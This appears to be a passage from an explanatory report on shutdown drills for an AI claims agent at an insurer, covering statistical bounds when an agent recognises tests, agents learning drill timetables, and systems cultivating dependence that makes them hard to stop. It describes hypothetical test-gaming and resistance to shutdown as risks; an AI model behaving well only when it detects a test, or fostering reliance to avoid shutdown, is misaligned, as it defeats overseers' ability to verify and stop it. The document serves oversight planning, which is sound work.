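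Suppose the insurer holds 60 drills and the claims agent hands over its work properly every time. The agent could still fail occasionally. Statisticians put a limit on the failure rate by finding the rate at which 60 clean drills in a row would happen by luck only 5% of the time. For *n* clean drills, this 95% upper bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

which is about 4.9% for 60 drills.

Now suppose the agent recognises a drill with probability *r*, and always behaves when it does. Only the unrecognised drills can reveal a failure, so the upper bound on its failure rate in real stops becomes

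(1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)) ÷ (1 − *r*)

| Chance that the agent recognises a drill | Upper bound after 60 clean drills | Clean drills needed for a bound of 4.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.9% | 60 |
| 50% | 9.7% | 122 |
| 90% | 49% | 614 |
| 95% | 97% | 1,229 |

If the agent recognises 90% of drills, the insurer can no longer rule out that it would fail in almost half of all real stops. If it recognises slightly more than 95%, the insurer cannot rule out any failure rate, because even an agent that failed in every real stop would have more than a 5% chance of passing all 60 drills.

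The formula assumes that every drill has the same chance of revealing a failure, that one drill does not affect the next, and that staff notice every failure. It also assumes that an agent which doesn't recognise a drill acts as it would in a real stop. Some models may behave worse when they recognise a test, because a simulation has no real consequences, and the drills would then make the agent look less reliable than it is. The insurer also has to know *r*, and can't get it from the AUROC scores, because they measure how well a model ranks transcripts, while *r* depends on how sure the agent has to be before it changes its behaviour.

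Finally, the formula assumes that the agent never mistakes a real stop for a drill, as Volkswagen's software sometimes mistook ordinary driving for a test. If it makes this mistake with probability *f*, it will also behave well in those real stops, and the bound shrinks to

(1 − *f*) × (1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)) ÷ (1 − *r*)

With *r* at 90% and *f* at 50%, the bound is 24%. If both are 90%, it returns to 4.9%. An agent that suspects a drill in nine out of ten drills therefore weakens the evidence only if it suspects one less often during real stops.

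Developers have begun to compare how models behave in tests and in real use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model called Beam mentions being tested in each setting. The rates were similar, except in a test of jailbreaks. This result is more useful than a low rate in tests alone, although the report notes that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

### When the system learns from the drills

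An agent that doesn't recognise the first drill may recognise the fortieth. If it keeps notes between tasks, those notes may record that every stop on the first Monday of the month ended within an hour. If the developer trains the next version on records of past drills, that version may start with the same information. Volkswagen had to update its cars' software to make them better at recognising emissions tests, but an agent with a memory could get better at recognising drills without anyone changing its software.

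Suppose the agent recognises none of the first ten drills and 90% of the next fifty. If it passes all 60, the upper bound on its failure rate in real stops is about 19%. Roughly 15 unrecognised drills would have given the same bound, so the last fifty drills added only about as much evidence as five unrecognised ones.

The insurer wants the agent to get better at handing over its work, just as it wants staff to improve with practice. Learning becomes a problem when the agent learns the signs of a drill instead. The insurer can check for this by changing those signs, such as the time of the drill. If handovers have become excellent on Monday mornings but are still poor on a Thursday night, the agent has probably learned the timetable. The insurer should also keep drill schedules and results out of the agent's memory and the files it can search, and restart its count of clean drills whenever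 the supplier replaces the model.

### When the system changes what depends on it

An agent could behave perfectly in every drill and still become more disruptive to stop each month. One account lists six properties that can make an AI system hard to unplug: its power grows too fast for anyone to react, its power grows without anyone noticing, it has enough backups to survive the loss of any one machine, it defends itself, it spreads, or people depend on it.

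When people depend on a system, stopping it does more harm, so managers become more reluctant to stop it. The people who benefit from the system also have a reason to oppose a shutdown, as GPT-4o's users did. A supplier that competes for customers has an incentive to encourage dependence, whether or not its system is dangerous. The same account predicts that emotional attachment will soon create about as much pressure against shutting systems down as economic dependence does.

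Sienicki and Sienicki argue that extensive delegation to an AI system could gradually reduce people's influence over important decisions, even if no person or machine intended it. They add that delegation alone does not have to have this effect, because people may keep the right to decide and the means to replace the system.

The process could look ordinary at an insurer. The claims agent finishes a claim and offers to write the weekly report as well. The manager accepts because it saves an hour. The next month, the agent offers to answer builders' questions, and soon nobody else knows which builder is waiting for which payment. If the developer trained the agent to get high ratings or to be used more often, the agent may have learned to make such offers simply because people accept them.

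Suppose 40 of the insurer's tasks depend on the agent in January, and the number grows by 5% a month. By the following January it will be about 72. A dependency map updated once a year would by then be missing 32 of those tasks, almost half. The insurer could require a manager to name a fallback before the agent takes on any new task, and record who suggested the task. If most new tasks began with the agent's suggestions, managers should ask whether they would have chosen to delegate so much without them.

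The agent may also help to write the map, since it can read thousands of contracts and emails faster than any employee. But it may miss the same things that staff have overlooked, or uses of itself that nobody has documented. Staff can check its list by making their own without its help. Suppose the agent finds 60 dependants, staff find 50, and 40 appear on both lists. The agent has found 80% of those that staff know about. If it has also found 80% of the others, the true total is about 75 (60 ÷ 0.8). The two lists together contain 70, so about five are still missing.

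Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. It works only if the lists are independent. If staff and the agent consulted the same out-of-date register, they would agree too often and the estimate would be too low. Network records are a better second source, since they can reveal programs that call the agent even if nobody has documented them.

### Tests that do not need the system's cooperation

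Test recognition is a problem for only part of a shutdown drill. Once the agent is off, it can't influence how many claims a person processes that afternoon. Much of what the insurer needs to know is about people, substitutes and suppliers.

| What the insurer measures | How the system could affect the result |
|---|---|
| Claims that staff finish without it | Through the notes it left and the skills staff have lost |
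| Whether the supplier answers an emergency call | Not at all, unless it handles the call |
| How many requests the backup can process | Not at all, if the backup runs separately |
| Whether its handover was complete | Directly |
| Whether the map is complete | Directly, if it helped to write the map |

The insurer can therefore learn a good deal about how disruptive stopping the agent would be, even if it doesn't trust the agent. Staff can check the agent's handover by comparing its list of unfinished claims with the claims database. They can also switch the agent off without asking for handover notes and see how they manage. They will probably manage less well than they would with a good handover, so the result is a safer basis for planning. A tabletop exercise can't replace these drills, because the person playing the AI can only guess what it would do.

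Unannounced withdrawals from real work also make drills more like emergencies. If the insurer uses the same command for maintenance, drills and emergencies, and gives no warning of any of them, the agent has much less information to tell them apart, so *r* and *f* in the formula move closer together. The insurer can begin with a small share of its customers, as in a staged withdrawal, and pick the times at random.

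After the EPA changed its approach in 2015, manufacturers knew that extra tests were possible but not which ones to expect. The insurer can similarly tell staff and customers that short interruptions will happen during the year without saying when. This shows the people affected more respect than complete secrecy would, and it reveals little to the agent.

### Where those tests fall short

Unannounced withdrawals give evidence slowly. If the insurer holds one a month and all of them go well, the upper bound on the agent's failure rate is still about 22% after a year, even if the agent never recognises a drill. The bound takes five years to fall to 4.9%, and by then the supplier will probably have replaced the model several times. An insurer that runs many copies of the agent could withdraw one every day and reach 60 drills in two months. That would show how the agent responds when one copy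 stops, but losing all the copies at once might go differently.

Some differences between a drill and an emergency are also hard to remove. Before a real stop, engineers may have spent the morning investigating a fault, and an agent that reads their messages could notice. The insurer could stage a false investigation, but it can't do so every month without exhausting its engineers. And if the agent misbehaves only in very rare circumstances, such as when it is being permanently replaced after a serious error, ordinary drills may never reproduce those circumstances. Volkswagen's second car stayed below the limit for long stretches of flat highway, so even careful measurements there would have shown nothing wrong.

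The substitute may be another language model, which can also recognise a test. If the insurer tests it with invented claims, the substitute may give better answers than it would give real customers. Testing it with copies of real claims would be more reliable. If the two models come from the same developer, they may also share a weakness, so good behaviour by one is not independent evidence about the other.

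People change their behaviour in drills too. A supplier that knows about a test may assign its best engineers to it, and staff may work through lunch because they expect the agent back by evening. Improving the AI would not fix this. Running the drill without warning helps with the supplier. Staff, however, will soon notice if interruptions always end the same day, so a drill that lasts several days should have no announced end.

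None of these tests can show what would happen if the agent did not stop. The insurer would still know how long its staff can manage without the agent, which would help if it had to disconnect its own network to contain the problem. But it would have planned for the loss of one system, and might also lose the backup, the claims database and the telephones.

Unannounced withdrawals are often least acceptable for the systems that most need them. In a hospital, for example, withdrawing a model without warning could injure a patient. The hospital can still use recordings and copies of real scans, which don't need the model's cooperation. But if it always announces its live drills, it should give little weight to the model's good behaviour in them and plan for a shutdown in which the model hands over nothing.
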